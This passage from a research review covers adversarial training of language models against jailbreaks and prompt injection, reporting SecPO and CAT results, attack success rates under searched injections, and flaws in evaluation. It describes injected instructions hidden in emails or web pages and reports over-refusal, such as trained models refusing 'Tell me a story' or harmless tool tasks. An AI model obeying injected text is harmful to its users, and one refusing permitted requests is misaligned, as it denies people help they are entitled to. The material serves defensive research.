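Both methods made every model much less useful, and CAT reduced Mistral's score from 91.0% to 15.8%. Xhonneux and colleagues saw much smaller losses on Mistral, with CAT lowering its MMLU accuracy from 54.3% to 50.7% and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.74 to 5.81. Multiple-choice tests can miss a large decline in the quality of written answers.

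### Negative results on prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in data a model reads, such as an email or a web page. The model should complete the user's harmless request and ignore the injected instruction. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether continuous adversarial training could teach Llama-3.1-8B to do this. They added ten trainable embeddings to each injected instruction, optimised them for five or ten steps, and then updated the model with DPO.

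| Training | Success of fixed attacks | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed textual examples | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Embeddings at random positions, 5 / 10 steps | 7.0 / 4.4% | 45.3 / 40.4% | 82.6 / 79.8% |
| Embeddings between sentences, 5 / 10 steps | 3.3 / 2.2% | 45.2 / 25.9% | 83.0 / 69.7% |
| Embeddings at the end, 5 / 10 steps | 4.4 / 2.2% | 46.7 / 38.9% | 83.5 / 80.4% |

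All six continuous versions did worse than training on fixed textual examples, which needs no search. More steps made the models more secure but less capable.

But the test attacks were also fixed texts, which favours a model trained on fixed texts. When Chen and colleagues attacked that model with a search of up to 800 attempts per request, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 89.1%. They did not run this search against the continuous versions, so the comparison doesn't show which method better resists a determined attacker.

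The experiment also differed from CAT by inserting new embeddings instead of perturbing existing ones and by using DPO without a separate utility loss. CAT's task is arguably easier, because the same refusal is a correct answer to every harmful request, while a model facing an injection has to complete the user's task. The results therefore suggest that the method doesn't transfer directly to prompt injection, but they don't contradict its success against jailbreaks.

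Chen and colleagues instead trained on injections that another language model rewrote up to 240 times for each example. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors. They also changed DPO's loss, which compares the trained model with the original on the same injected text, where the original usually follows the injection. Their version, SecPO, gives the original model the text without the injection.

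Suppose the original model prefers the right answer by 9 to 1 on clean text but the attacker's answer by 9 to 1 on injected text, and training has brought the odds on injected text to 1 to 1. DPO compares the new odds with the original model's odds on injected text. They are much better, so with β = 1 it multiplies the gradient by only 0.1. SecPO compares them with the original model's odds on clean text, which are much higher, so it multiplies the gradient by 0.9. CAPO already uses an unperturbed prompt for the original model, but Xhonneux and colleagues chose this for stability.

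| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, success within 800 attempts | Qwen3.6-27B, success within 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples, DPO | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Searched examples, DPO | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Searched examples, SecPO | 12.3% | 13.3% |

Average scores on six tests of usefulness stayed within about a point of the original models'. The injections used to train Qwen came from the search on Llama, so a developer can reuse injections without repeating the search. The compute saved by using continuous perturbations matters less if one compute-intensive search can serve many models.

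### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, so a low attack success rate means little without a test on harmless requests. In Xhonneux and colleagues' test, Zephyr trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of simple harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the request began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learnt to refuse commands as well as harmful content.

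Standard benchmarks did not reveal this because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template to 5,700 MMLU questions, the original Zephyr refused none, their own version of Zephyr refused 217, and R2D2 refused 308.

Testing only simple requests can also miss excessive refusals. Zephyr trained with CAT answered 97.5% of simple requests but only 50.8% of XSTest's questions. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT reduced the share of XSTest questions answered from 98.0% to 40.0%. One version of WARDEN stopped every attack on the same model but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

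Chen and colleagues also report over-refusal in commercial models. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 harmless tasks that require tools, Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attribute much of Claude's lower score to excessive refusals.

### Weak evaluation

Xhonneux and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *MixAT* all tested their models on 40 harmful requests, because strong attacks take a lot of computation. If an attack succeeds on none of the 40 requests, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

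Results for the same attack also vary between teams. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded against Zephyr 60% of the time when the model was trained with R2D2 and 10% when it was trained with their own method. *MixAT*, apparently testing the same two models, reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the other method, which reverses the ranking. PAIR uses a second language model to write its prompts, so differences in that model or its settings could change the outcome.

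Automatic judges add further errors. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the answers their judge counted as successful attacks were harmless. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their judge labelled some harmful answers safe. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that the benchmark's official rule, which looks for a particular word in the answer, had counted 67 failed attacks as successes. Requiring nine judgements from three language models to agree produced no errors on the same outputs.
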